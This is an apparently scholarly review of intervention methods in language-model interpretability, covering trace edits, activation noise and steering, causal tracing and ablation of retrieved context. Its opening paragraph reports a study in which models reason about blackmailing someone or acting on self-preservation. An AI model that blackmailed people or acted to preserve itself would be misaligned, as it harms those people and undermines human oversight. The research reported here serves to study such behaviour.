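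*Thought Branches* (2025) compares the two approaches in scenarios where a model may decide to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Hand-written replacements had little effect on how often the model did either. Nor did sentences from other models, or sentences that the same model had written in other contexts. Resampled replacements had much larger effects, and for some target sentences they eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. The hand-written sentences often fitted poorly into the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored or soon overwrote them. If a hand-written edit has no effect, then, this is weak evidence that the original sentence didn't matter. (Sentences about self-preservation had little effect even when resampled, which makes a stronger case that they were unimportant.)

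The source of the surrounding text may also matter. Aravindan and Kejriwal put their errors into reference solutions, whereas von Recum and colleagues used each model's own traces, so their recovery rates are not directly comparable. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tests this difference by using solution openings from both the model itself and other sources. A large model inserts an error into the first 100 tokens of a solution, for example by changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the model under test completes it. The paper reports the recovery rate as a percentage of the model's success rate without an error, which provides the zero-dose baseline that a raw recovery rate lacks.

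Hand-written edits sometimes work. In the box-swap task, Qwen3 14B almost never wrote a wrong arrangement on its own, yet it followed nearly every one Xin inserted. This may be because each line of a box-swap solution has to build on the one before, while a model writing freely can return to its earlier plan.

Resampling may not produce the error an experimenter wants to test. If a model always calculates 15 × 2 correctly, an experimenter could sample thousands of versions of that step without finding one that says 32. Resampled sentences can also contain unintended differences. A version in which the model decides against blackmail may also introduce a new plan or a more cautious tone, either of which could change what follows. A directed edit changes one value and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, which makes its effect easier to interpret but the text less natural. When both methods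 are possible, a step that has a large effect under each is very likely to matter. If only the resampled version has an effect, the experimenter has to find out which of its differences was responsible.

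## Adding noise and steering to hidden activations

Editing a trace can't directly change computation that the model never writes down. For example, a model can write that a hypotenuse is 16 but go on using the correct value, 13. An experimenter with access to the network can alter its hidden activations instead. The dose, which is the size of the alteration, can then take any value, but it has no obvious unit, and the altered activation may be one that no text would produce.

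Most of these experiments alter the residual stream, a running total that each layer of the network takes as input and adds to. For one token at one layer, it is a vector h of several thousand numbers. The norm of h is its geometric length.

### Three graded operations

| Operation | Formula | Dose | Zero dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | h′ = h + σε | σ, the scale of the random vector ε | h unchanged | None, since σ has no upper limit |
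| Partial patching | h′ = (1 − λ)h + λh\* | λ, the share of the way to h\*, an activation from another input | h unchanged | λ = 1, where h\* replaces h |
| Steering | h′ = h + αv | α, the multiple of a chosen direction v | h unchanged | None, since α has no upper limit |

For noise, each number in ε is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If h contains n numbers, the added vector has a norm of about σ√n, which is about 6.4 when σ = 0.1 and n = 4,096. Noise of that size could overwhelm a small activation but have little effect on a large one, so researchers often express σ as a multiple of the activations' ordinary standard deviation.

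Partial patching has a natural full dose, but its intermediate doses can produce unusual activations. If h and h\* are at right angles and each has a norm of 10, the point halfway between them has a norm of only about 7.1, and perhaps no input would produce it.

For steering, v is usually the mean activation over texts that express some concept minus the mean over texts that don't. If v keeps its original length, α = 1 moves an activation by the difference between the two means. If the experimenter rescales v to length 1, α is an absolute distance, which is hard to interpret until divided by the typical norm of h. Steering also allows negative doses, which should push the response in the opposite direction.

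*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) shows how much the unit of dose matters. The typical difference between the medical categories it studied had a norm of 18.1 in Qwen3-8B and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B. An absolute dose that steered the Qwen model was 0.02 times the typical difference in Gemma. At that dose, the direction changed 13 of Gemma's 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random direction. A dose of 0.55 times the typical difference changed 118. A researcher who had used the same α in both models might have concluded that Gemma did not respond to the direction.

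### Causal tracing and the choice of noise

Meng, Bau and colleagues made activation noise a common tool in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their method, causal tracing, looks for the parts of a network that recall a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it has three runs:

1. Run the prompt normally, and record every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
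2. Add noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" at the input, which lowers that probability.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its recorded value, and measure how much of the probability returns.

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points.

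These figures depend on the noise scale, which Meng and colleagues set at three times the standard deviation of the input vectors. If the noise were much weaker, the model would still answer "Seattle" and there would be nothing to restore, while much stronger noise might disturb the rest of the network too much for one restored activation to help. In 2023, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared adding noise with replacing the subject with another real one, and found that the two methods could lead to different conclusions about which parts of the network matter. They recommended replacement because noise can push activations off-distribution. Researchers who use noise can repeat the tracing at several scales and check whether restoring the same activations has the largest effect each time.

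### Stable regions

Small changes to an activation often have almost no effect on the output. In *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs*, Janiak and colleagues (2024) moved activations gradually from one prompt's value to another's. The output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply over a narrow range of doses. They called the areas where the output hardly changes stable regions, and found that these became more distinct with training and model size.

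Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied the edges of these regions, using an angle as the dose. They rotated an activation h towards a direction d without changing its norm:

h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · |h| · d⊥

Here d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to h, rescaled to length 1. An angle of 0° leaves h unchanged, and 90° replaces it completely. They rotated activations in layer 2 and measured how far the activations in the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle was the dose at which this movement passed a set threshold.

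They wanted to know whether the network is especially sensitive to directions that mean something, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". Their test mixed two directions. Let x and y be the amounts of each direction needed to break the plateau, as fractions of the amount needed when that direction is used alone. The results fitted the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

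If p = 2, an equal mixture of two directions breaks the plateau at the same dose as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture needs a higher dose, so the network is more sensitive to the pure directions. The average p was 2.42 for meaningful directions and 2.05 for differences between randomly paired texts. For meaningful directions, p was above 2 in all six models tested.

The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.42, an equal mixture has to go only about 6% further than a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that the network may be correcting errors by suppressing stray signals while letting meaningful ones through. They note that the plateaus could have another cause, such as general robustness learned in training.

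A flat start to a dose-response curve is weak evidence that an activation doesn't matter, because the doses may have been too small to move the activation out of its stable region. Averaging over questions with different thresholds can also smooth out the jumps, so it helps to plot some questions individually.

### Self-repair

A response can also be small because later layers compensate for the change. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023), removing one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, caused a later one to contribute more to the answer. Rushing and Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that such repair is common but usually incomplete, and varies a lot between prompts. Part of the repair comes from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the network chooses a token, so removing one contribution makes the others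 larger.

Suppose one part of the network adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct answer. When the experimenter removes it, later layers add 1.5 more than before, so the logit falls by only 0.5. The part has a direct effect of 2.0 and a total effect of 0.5. The experimenter can measure both by running the ablation twice, once with the later layers' outputs allowed to change and once with them held at the values recorded before the ablation. This is the same comparison as between regenerated and frozen continuations of a trace. Repeating it at several doses would show whether the compensation grows with the damage or fails once the damage is large enough.

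### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some models do their intermediate reasoning in activations instead of text, so there are no written steps to delete. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested two methods of building such models. Coconut feeds the network's final activation back in as the next input, without converting it to a word. CODI trains a model to match the activations of another model that reasons in text. They applied each method to GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Qwen3-4B, with six hidden steps before the answer.

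In one experiment, researchers replaced one step at a time with a vector of zeros, let the model recompute everything after that step, and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10–20% of their answers or more. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the rate was mostly below 10%. The effect varied by step and was often largest for steps in the middle. It was smaller in stronger models.

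This is good evidence that the hidden steps affect the answer, but the comparison between tasks is less reliable. A GSM8K answer can be any number, and the measure counts a change from one wrong number to another. A weak model that is unsure of its answer could therefore score highly on GSM8K without relying on the step more than it does on other tasks.

Zeroing is also a single, extreme dose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may produce activations unlike any the model normally has. They compared it with five milder replacements, including the average activation and added noise at one fixed scale. In a CODI model based on Llama, the noisier replacements changed fewer answers but produced a similar pattern across steps. The relative importance of the steps therefore seems more reliable than the size of any one effect. Gradually shrinking a step towards its average would show how much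 of the effect remains when activations are closer to normal.

They also stopped the reasoning early, after each step, and asked for the answer. On CommonsenseQA, the share of questions solved rose quickly and levelled off within the first few steps. On GSM8K, it often kept rising until the sixth step. But they counted a question as solved from the first step that gave the right answer, even if the model later switched to a wrong one, so these curves can never fall. Lucky guesses also accumulate under this rule, so a model that made a new random guess at each of six steps would "solve" 74% of five-option questions.

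Finally, they measured how much changing each step affected the answer the model would give at every later step. In models that reasoned in text, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighboring steps, compared with 33% if influence had been spread evenly over all pairs. In the hidden-vector models, more of the influence skipped intermediate steps. However, the interventions were not equivalent, because changing one activation in a written step leaves the step's words in place, while a hidden step consists only of its activation.

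### Testing whether a written trace mediates the answer

Activation patching can also test whether a model uses written reasoning, and at which layer. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, gave a model one prompt with reasoning and one without. They then ran the prompt with reasoning again, replacing the activations at the reasoning tokens in one layer with activations from the other prompt, and measured how much the log-probability of the answer dropped. As a control, they patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. Their CoT Mediation Index (CMI) for a layer is

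CMI = (drop from reasoning tokens − drop from control tokens) / (sum of the two drops)

They set negative values to zero. If patching the reasoning costs 0.6 and the control costs 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. These are some of the averages over all layers, for 20 questions from StrategyQA:

| Model | Mean CMI | Layers above zero, average per question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0 |
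| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2 |
| phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0.0 |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that reasoning training does more than model size to make a model use its reasoning. The two Phi-4 models fit this conclusion, but the Qwen3 models don't, because they were also trained to reason and the larger two score almost zero.

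A low score does not necessarily mean that the model bypassed the reasoning. The dataset supplied that reasoning as facts and subquestions, so the experiment tested whether a model uses helpful text it is given rather than its own trace. The patches also came from the same token positions in the shorter prompt, where the answer directly follows the question. Some patches may therefore have given the model information about the answer, which would make the drop smaller. And because the index is a ratio, drops of 0.006 and 0.002 score the same as drops of 0.6 and 0.2.

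A low score in a late layer can also mean that the model has already processed the reasoning and moved the information elsewhere, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out. Kawada and Kellis (2026) report such a transfer in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a problem with a suggested answer, then patched activations at the suggestion and at the position where the model answers. Patching the suggestion affected the answer more in early layers, the two effects were equal at about layer 25 of 32, and patching the answer position had the larger effect after that. Patching only the suggestion in layer 28 would have badly understated how much the model used it.

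The same index ranged from 0 to 0.87 across 20 GSM8K problems, and it was 0 on five of them. These results come from DialoGPT-large, a model built for casual conversation, so they are weak evidence about models that can do arithmetic.

### The theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what a steering curve should look like in a simplified language model. They assume that:

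- each token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept;
- a token's probability depends only on whether it shares the context's concept, and is higher if it does;
- the model stores one vector for each context and converts it to logits in a single linear step;
- the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly;
- the steering direction is a difference of means.

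Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z in contexts that express the target concept, minus its average in the contexts used for comparison. It follows from these assumptions that steering with strength α changes the probability of z from p(z) to

p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′))

where the sum covers every token z′. In an invented example, the target concept is sadness, and M is 0 for "fine", 2 for "sad" and 3 for "despair". The probabilities, in percent, would be:

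| Steering strength α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | 90 | 51 | 9 | 0 |
| "sad" | 9 | 38 | 50 | 14 |
| "despair" | 1 | 11 | 41 | 86 |
| Both sadness words | 10 | 49 | 91 | 100 |

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the current average, and the average rises with α. The probability of "sad" therefore rises and then falls as "despair", which has a higher M, becomes more likely. The probability of the concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve. A researcher who recorded only the probability of "sad" would find a non-monotone response even though steering was working as intended.

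The theory also predicts that when α is near zero, prediction error on ordinary text rises in proportion to α², whichever way the experimenter steers. In a real transformer, the error stops rising at very large doses because normalization rescales h + αv, so h makes up a smaller share of the result as α grows. A plateau may therefore mean that the prompt no longer affects the output, which matters when interpreting the curve's efficacy.

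Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, with concepts such as joy, depression and evil. The probabilities of individual tokens consistently rose and then fell, and prediction error consistently grew. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped, with exceptions where the most likely next token became a punctuation mark and the text broke down. It is reassuring that these shapes appear even in real contexts, which mix many concepts, but one can't use the theory to predict what dose a particular model needs.

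### Near-linear and non-monotone curves

The response to steering can look almost linear at small doses. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models along directions for five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, and scored the models' answers to a moral questionnaire. They used seven doses, from −0.20 to 0.20 times the typical norm of an activation. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation in the response.

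That figure is less impressive than it sounds because Yu and colleagues used linearity to choose the layer. They tried every layer, discarded those where the line fitted poorly or sloped the wrong way, and kept the steepest of the rest. The result shows that nearly every combination had at least one layer with a near-linear response, but it doesn't show that the response is usually linear. Most smooth curves also look straight over a short enough range, and a good fit doesn't imply a large effect. The average slope for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 1.42, so the largest dose moved its score by only about 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

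The range was short because higher doses caused larger drops on a general knowledge test. In the models checked, scores fell by at most 2.25 percentage points at doses up to 0.20, but by around 5 points in some models at a dose of 0.40.

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, used much larger doses. The experiment began by fine-tuning two copies of a model, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. A probe could tell their activations apart almost perfectly. Zolfaghari then added the direction that separated them to the copy trained on correct answers, at up to twice the typical norm, and recorded how often it answered incorrectly. These are three of the seven runs, with 60 answers per dose, in percent:

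| Dose (activation norms) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 78 | 53 | 80 | 80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-2B (one of three runs) | 70 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 72 |

None of the seven curves rose or fell steadily. Zolfaghari drew no causal conclusion, because most differences were small compared with sampling error and the text often degenerated into repeated words at doses of 1 or more in either direction. The increase of about 25 points in Llama's errors at doses of −1 and 1 is probably too large to be sampling error. But steering along a direction that controlled correctness should have reduced errors at one sign of the dose and increased them at the other, so an increase at both looks more like general damage. The scores are also doubtful because they were based on each response's similarity to reference answers, which means little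 for a string of repeated words.

The most useful follow-up would be to test doses between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that some doses may change answers without ruining the text, and Zolfaghari's smallest nonzero dose was five times the largest that Yu and colleagues used.

### Matched random directions

Steering in any direction can change a model's answer if the dose is large enough, so a steering curve needs a comparison with random directions at the same dose. Kawada and Kellis ran such a test on models that had seen a suggested answer. For example, a calculator gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, but the correct answer is 127. A check of the last digit would catch 138 but not 137. They found a direction that separated suggestions that pass such a check from those that fail, and steered along it to see whether the model became more likely to accept the suggestion.

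In Gemma-4-E4B, the response had a slope of 0.199 per unit of dose, with a 95% interval from 0.179 to 0.216. Ten random directions produced slopes within ±0.023. Steering also changed the model's written answers. Its acceptance rate rose steadily from 37% to 53% over seven doses, while a random direction changed it by 1.5 points. Kawada and Kellis describe the slope as a change in acceptance in one place and in a log-probability margin in another, so its absolute size is hard to interpret, but comparing it with the slopes for random directions is still informative.

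A probe was better at identifying which suggestions passed the check in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma, with a score of 0.84 compared with 0.75, but the steering slope in Llama was only −0.045. The interval, from −0.091 to −0.013, excludes zero, so this is better described as a small effect in the wrong direction than as no effect, which is how Kawada and Kellis treat it. They repeated the test in other layers and found no large response, which makes it unlikely that they had steered at the wrong layer.

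Ten random directions are enough to show that 0.199 is unusual, because it is nearly nine times the edge of the random range. A closer result would need more. If the chosen direction were no different from the others, it would still have a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of having the largest effect. Getting that chance below 5% by ranking alone takes at least 20 random directions.

The effect of random directions depends on the dose. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies sign errors in mathematics, and its control interventions changed the outcome once in 4,215 trials. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) used doses large enough to saturate the response. Random directions changed 10–30% of decisions, compared with 78–99% for the chosen direction. Without the control, a researcher might have attributed the whole effect to the chosen direction.

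The kind of random direction also matters, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a vector of independent random numbers doesn't reflect this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that, by one measure, the most responsive directions had up to 70 times the effect of the least responsive. They regard the average difference in activations between randomly paired texts as a stricter control, because it has the same statistical structure as a real steering direction but no shared meaning.

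### Why steering does not show normal use

Even a steep curve that far exceeds its random controls shows only the effect of adding a direction, which the model may never use on its own. Suppose the component of h along v ranges from −1 to 1 on ordinary questions, and the answer changes only if it reaches 5. Steering with α = 6 would be sufficient to change every answer, although natural variation along v never changes any.

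An added vector can also bypass the computation being studied. It stays in the residual stream until the output, where it can directly raise the probability of certain words. Steering works even in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model, which has no intermediate computation. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated a model's activations towards a "poverty" direction, it continued "The other day I met someone who" with a description of a man too poor to buy food. They caution that such results do not establish that the direction is a feature the model uses.

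Partial patching along a single direction comes closer to testing normal use. If v has length 1, the experimenter can replace just that component of h with its value from another input:

h′ = h + λ[(h\* − h) · v]v

At λ = 1, the component has a value that the model actually produced, though its combination with the rest of h may still be unusual. If the answer changes, this shows that naturally occurring differences along v can affect it.

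Kawada and Kellis did something similar with larger parts of the activation. They took 60 problems on which Llama-3.1-8B accepted the suggested answer 28 times. Replacing the activations with those from runs in which the model had not accepted the suggestion reduced acceptances to zero. Replacing only the part that could be read out as words left all 28 acceptances, while replacing everything else reduced them to zero again. The readable part contained words such as "incorrect", so it described a judgment about the suggestion without affecting whether the model accepted it.

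A failed steering experiment does not prove that a model ignores the information. The dose may have stayed inside a stable region, later layers may have undone the change, or the direction may have been poorly chosen. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* argues that a difference of means picks up patterns that merely accompany a concept, so part of every dose goes into directions that later layers do not use.

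## Removing and altering retrieved context

Retrieved passages are easier to edit than traces or activations. They come from outside the model, so an edited passage doesn't contradict anything the model has written, and it can resemble ordinary search results, which also contain gaps and errors. The main difficulty is that the model may have learned the same facts in training, so it may answer correctly without using the passage.

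### The no-context baseline

Because a model may already know the answer, experimenters also ask each question without a passage, as a no-context baseline. In *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), GPT-4o answered 47% of questions correctly without a passage and 94% with a correct one. The baseline was 63% for Olympic records and 9% for recent news, so a correct answer about recent news is much stronger evidence that the model used the passage than a correct answer about Olympic records.

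*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) sorts individual questions by whether the model's own answer is right and whether the passage is right. The four groups support different conclusions:

| Model's answer with no passage | Passage is right | Passage is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A right answer says nothing about use | Giving the passage's answer is evidence of use |
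| Wrong | A right answer is evidence of use | Giving the passage's answer is evidence of use, unless the model already made the same mistake |

A model can be able to answer a question from memory and still follow retrieved passages that contradict that answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a number, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They counted an answer as coming from memory if the model still gave the original number. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages in 220 cases, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of them. In another 205 cases it failed to produce the number without passages, but in six of these it still gave the original number when every passage contained the false one. Asking a question once without passages can therefore miss an answer that the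 model has memorized.

The baseline also gives a scale for partial removals. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, score a chosen set of passages in two ways:

Sufficiency = (accuracy with only the chosen passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

Necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the chosen passages) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

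Suppose accuracy is 40% with no passages, 90% with all of them, 85% with only the chosen passages and 80% with only the others. Sufficiency is (85 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.9 and necessity is (90 − 80)/(90 − 40) = 0.2, so the chosen passages are nearly enough alone, but the others can mostly replace them. Both scores become unreliable when the full set of passages adds little to accuracy, because the denominator is then close to zero.

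### Removing random sets of sentences

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a way to find which parts of a context led to an answer by removing many sentences at once. It has five steps:

1. The model answers with the full context, and the experimenter saves the answer.
2. The experimenter tosses a coin for each sentence in the context and deletes about half of them.
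3. The experimenter computes p, the probability of the original answer given the shortened context, and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
4. The experimenter repeats this with new coin tosses, 32 times or more.
5. A linear model learns to predict the result from which sentences remained. Its fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and so sets most of them to zero.

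Each sentence's weight is its score. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica came with 98 sentences of context, and two of them accounted for most of the answer. The method can find such sentences with only 32 deletions because the number of deletions it needs depends mainly on how many sentences matter and grows slowly with the total number of sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. Across three datasets and two models, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning, and leave-one-out, which deletes one sentence at a time.

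These tests cover only a narrow range of doses. Deleting each of 98 sentences with probability one half removes 49 on average, and nearly always between 39 and 59. An experimenter who wants a dose-response curve has to vary the share of sentences deleted.

Deleting a sentence can also change what the others mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Removing whole passages avoids most such problems but gives a coarser result.

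### When several passages state the same fact

Suppose that two passages, A and B, both state the answer, and that the model doesn't know it otherwise. With either passage, the probability of the original answer is 95%. With neither, it is 5%. Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero, because deleting one leaves the other. Random deletion sometimes removes both, so a linear model can detect that they matter. Ignoring LASSO's penalty, it would give each passage a weight of 2.94 and make these predictions:

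| Passages kept | Actual probability | Actual log(p / (1 − p)) | Predicted log(p / (1 − p)) | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95% | 2.94 | 4.42 | 99% |
| A only | 95% | 2.94 | 1.47 | 81% |
| B only | 95% | 2.94 | 1.47 | 81% |
| Neither | 5% | −2.94 | −1.47 | 19% |

The weights divide the full effect of 5.89 evenly, as Shapley values did for the two cisplatin steps. But the predictions are wrong in every row, because a linear model cannot represent "either is enough".

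More copies make this worse. If five passages state the answer, a random deletion has only a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five. There is a 36% chance that none of 32 deletions removes them all, and then each passage scores about zero. Even with unlimited deletions, each would get a weight of only 0.37, and the five weights would sum to 1.84, less than a third of the effect of removing all five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that their linear model might fail when many sources repeat the same information, and suggested checking its predictions on deletions not used to fit it.

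Real documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a report whose chart shows that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The report states this figure in four places. In a sample of questions about long documents, 19.5% depended on a fact that also appeared outside the marked evidence.

For a separate set of facts with such copies, Yuan and colleagues gave models six pages of a document and masked either the marked evidence or every place they had found that stated the fact. These are the percentages of initially correct answers that stayed correct:

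| Model | Marked evidence masked | Every known copy masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 31 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77 | 31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76 | 20 |

Masking both the marked evidence and the other copies of the fact shows that at least 41% of GPT-6.1 Sol's correct answers depended on the fact being somewhere on the page. Masking only the marked evidence would suggest that the model hardly needed the document. Random masks of the same area changed only 4–10% of the models' answers, so the drop in correct answers is mostly due to losing the fact. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 answers per model.

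The 53% that survived may not all reflect prior knowledge. Yuan and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Sol with questions about facts that seemed to appear only once, which it could not answer without the document. It still answered 19 of these questions correctly after the masking, and in 14 of those cases the fact turned out to be visible elsewhere. An experimenter has to search carefully for other copies of a fact before concluding that a model answered from memory.

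Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on documents with copies. The marked passage received about a third of the score it would have received as the only source, and all the copies together received about as much as a single source. This is close to the even split in the two-passage example.

Masking every copy of a fact in the retrieved context shows whether the answer depends on that fact, but not which copy the model used. Giving each copy a different wrong value could help identify that copy, although the disagreement might itself change how the model answers.

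### Successors to ContextCite

Several later methods aim to reduce the computation needed for such scores. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores, for example by using a smaller model in place of the original. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a model that uses attention weights to predict the effects of deletions, which makes scoring new examples efficient. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are needed to approximate every leave-one-out score with a guarantee. Even an exact leave-one-out score is zero when another passage states the same fact.

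Trinh and colleagues compared ContextCite and AttriBoT with TracLLM, which is designed for long contexts, and TokenShapley, which scores individual tokens. They took the passages that each method ranked highest and combined their sufficiency and necessity by multiplying the two and taking the square root. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Top passage | Top three passages |
|---|---|---|
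| TracLLM | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| TokenShapley | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The best method depends on how many passages the experimenter wants to find, and none comes close to 1.

Trinh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on relevant material and scored the passages again. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They regard this as a fault, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. But if the model has learned the fact, removing the passage matters less, so a measure of reliance on the passage should change.

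These scores are also poor at showing whether a particular answer came from memory. Abbas and colleagues used their false-number test to label answers as coming from memory or the retrieved text, then measured how well other methods could tell the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, ContextCite scored 0.507 and leave-one-out 0.541 for Qwen2.5-7B. After a deletion, the model can still give the same answer from memory or from another passage, whereas a false number makes the answer in the text differ from the one in memory.

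Comparing the model's uncertainty about the number with and without the passages worked better, scoring about 0.78, but the score fell to 0.65 for numbers the model could produce without any passage. The method mostly detects what a model knows, which only roughly indicates what it used.

### ClashEval and the size of an error

ClashEval is an early and unusually clear example of a graded edit to retrieved text. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,294 questions in six subjects (though their counts by subject add up to 1,278), each with a document containing the answer. For drug doses, sports records and news, they multiplied the correct number by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They shifted dates by up to a century and replaced names with increasingly absurd ones, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

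Wu and colleagues tested six models that were current in 2024. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. The models adopted the document's answer less often the further it was from the truth and the more confident they had been in their own answer. Wu and colleagues set the size of each error but not the model's confidence, so the link with confidence may reflect other differences between questions.

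One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation in adults. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o said 20 mg when it had no document. Its answers with five versions of the document were:

| Dose in the document (mg) | 3 | 12 | 30 | 45 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the correct dose | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Multiple of the model's own answer | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 15 |
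| GPT-4o's answer (mg) | 20 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 20 |

A researcher who tested only the 300 mg version would get the same answer as with no document and might conclude that the model had not used it. But the model answered 45 mg when the same document gave that figure, so it almost certainly processed the 300 mg figure too and discounted it as implausible. A larger edit can therefore change the answer less, which is a problem for any test that requires the response to rise steadily with the dose.

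GPT-4o rejected 12 mg but accepted 45 mg, even though 12 mg is closer to its own answer, so distance from that answer does not fully explain this case either. The direction of an error may matter as well as its size, so increases and decreases are worth plotting separately.

Abbas and colleagues found a similar pattern with false dates. These are the percentages of answers that kept the original date:

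| Distance of the false date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18–40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120–200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

They count all these answers as coming from memory. But a model that ignored the passages would keep the original date equally often at every distance. The increase from 4.6% to 16.3% suggests that the smaller model often read a distant date and rejected it. The rate for the nearest dates is therefore the best estimate of how often it ignored the passages, though that rate may also include some rejections.

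In about a quarter of cases, the larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, produced an answer containing the false date, the date learned in training and a statement that the source seemed wrong. Recording only whether the false date appears would miss this third type of response.

An incomplete edit can also make a model seem to rely on memory. Abbas and colleagues at first changed dates in the text of passages but not in their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. A model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title. Leaving the titles unchanged roughly doubled the measured rate of answers from memory.

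### Models from 2026

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested newer models on 450 questions such as who directed a given film. A sentence before each question stated a false answer of the right type, such as the name of another director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates are higher than ClashEval's but not directly comparable, because many of the questions were about obscure works, and the models may not have been able to answer them correctly even without the false sentence.

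In another condition, the model answered the question first and then saw the same sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then adopted the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the model having committed to its own answer. However, the second message also began with a warning that a new source disagreed, which could have caused some of the drop. A condition with the warning but no earlier answer would separate the two effects.

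The models adopted the false answer less often when the fact was well known. When they had answered first, the odds of adopting it fell by 31–40% each time the subject's Wikipedia page views rose by a factor of about 2.7. Instructions had an even larger effect. All five models followed the false sentence almost every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. An experimenter therefore has to keep the instruction the same at every dose, and the resulting curve describes reliance under that instruction.

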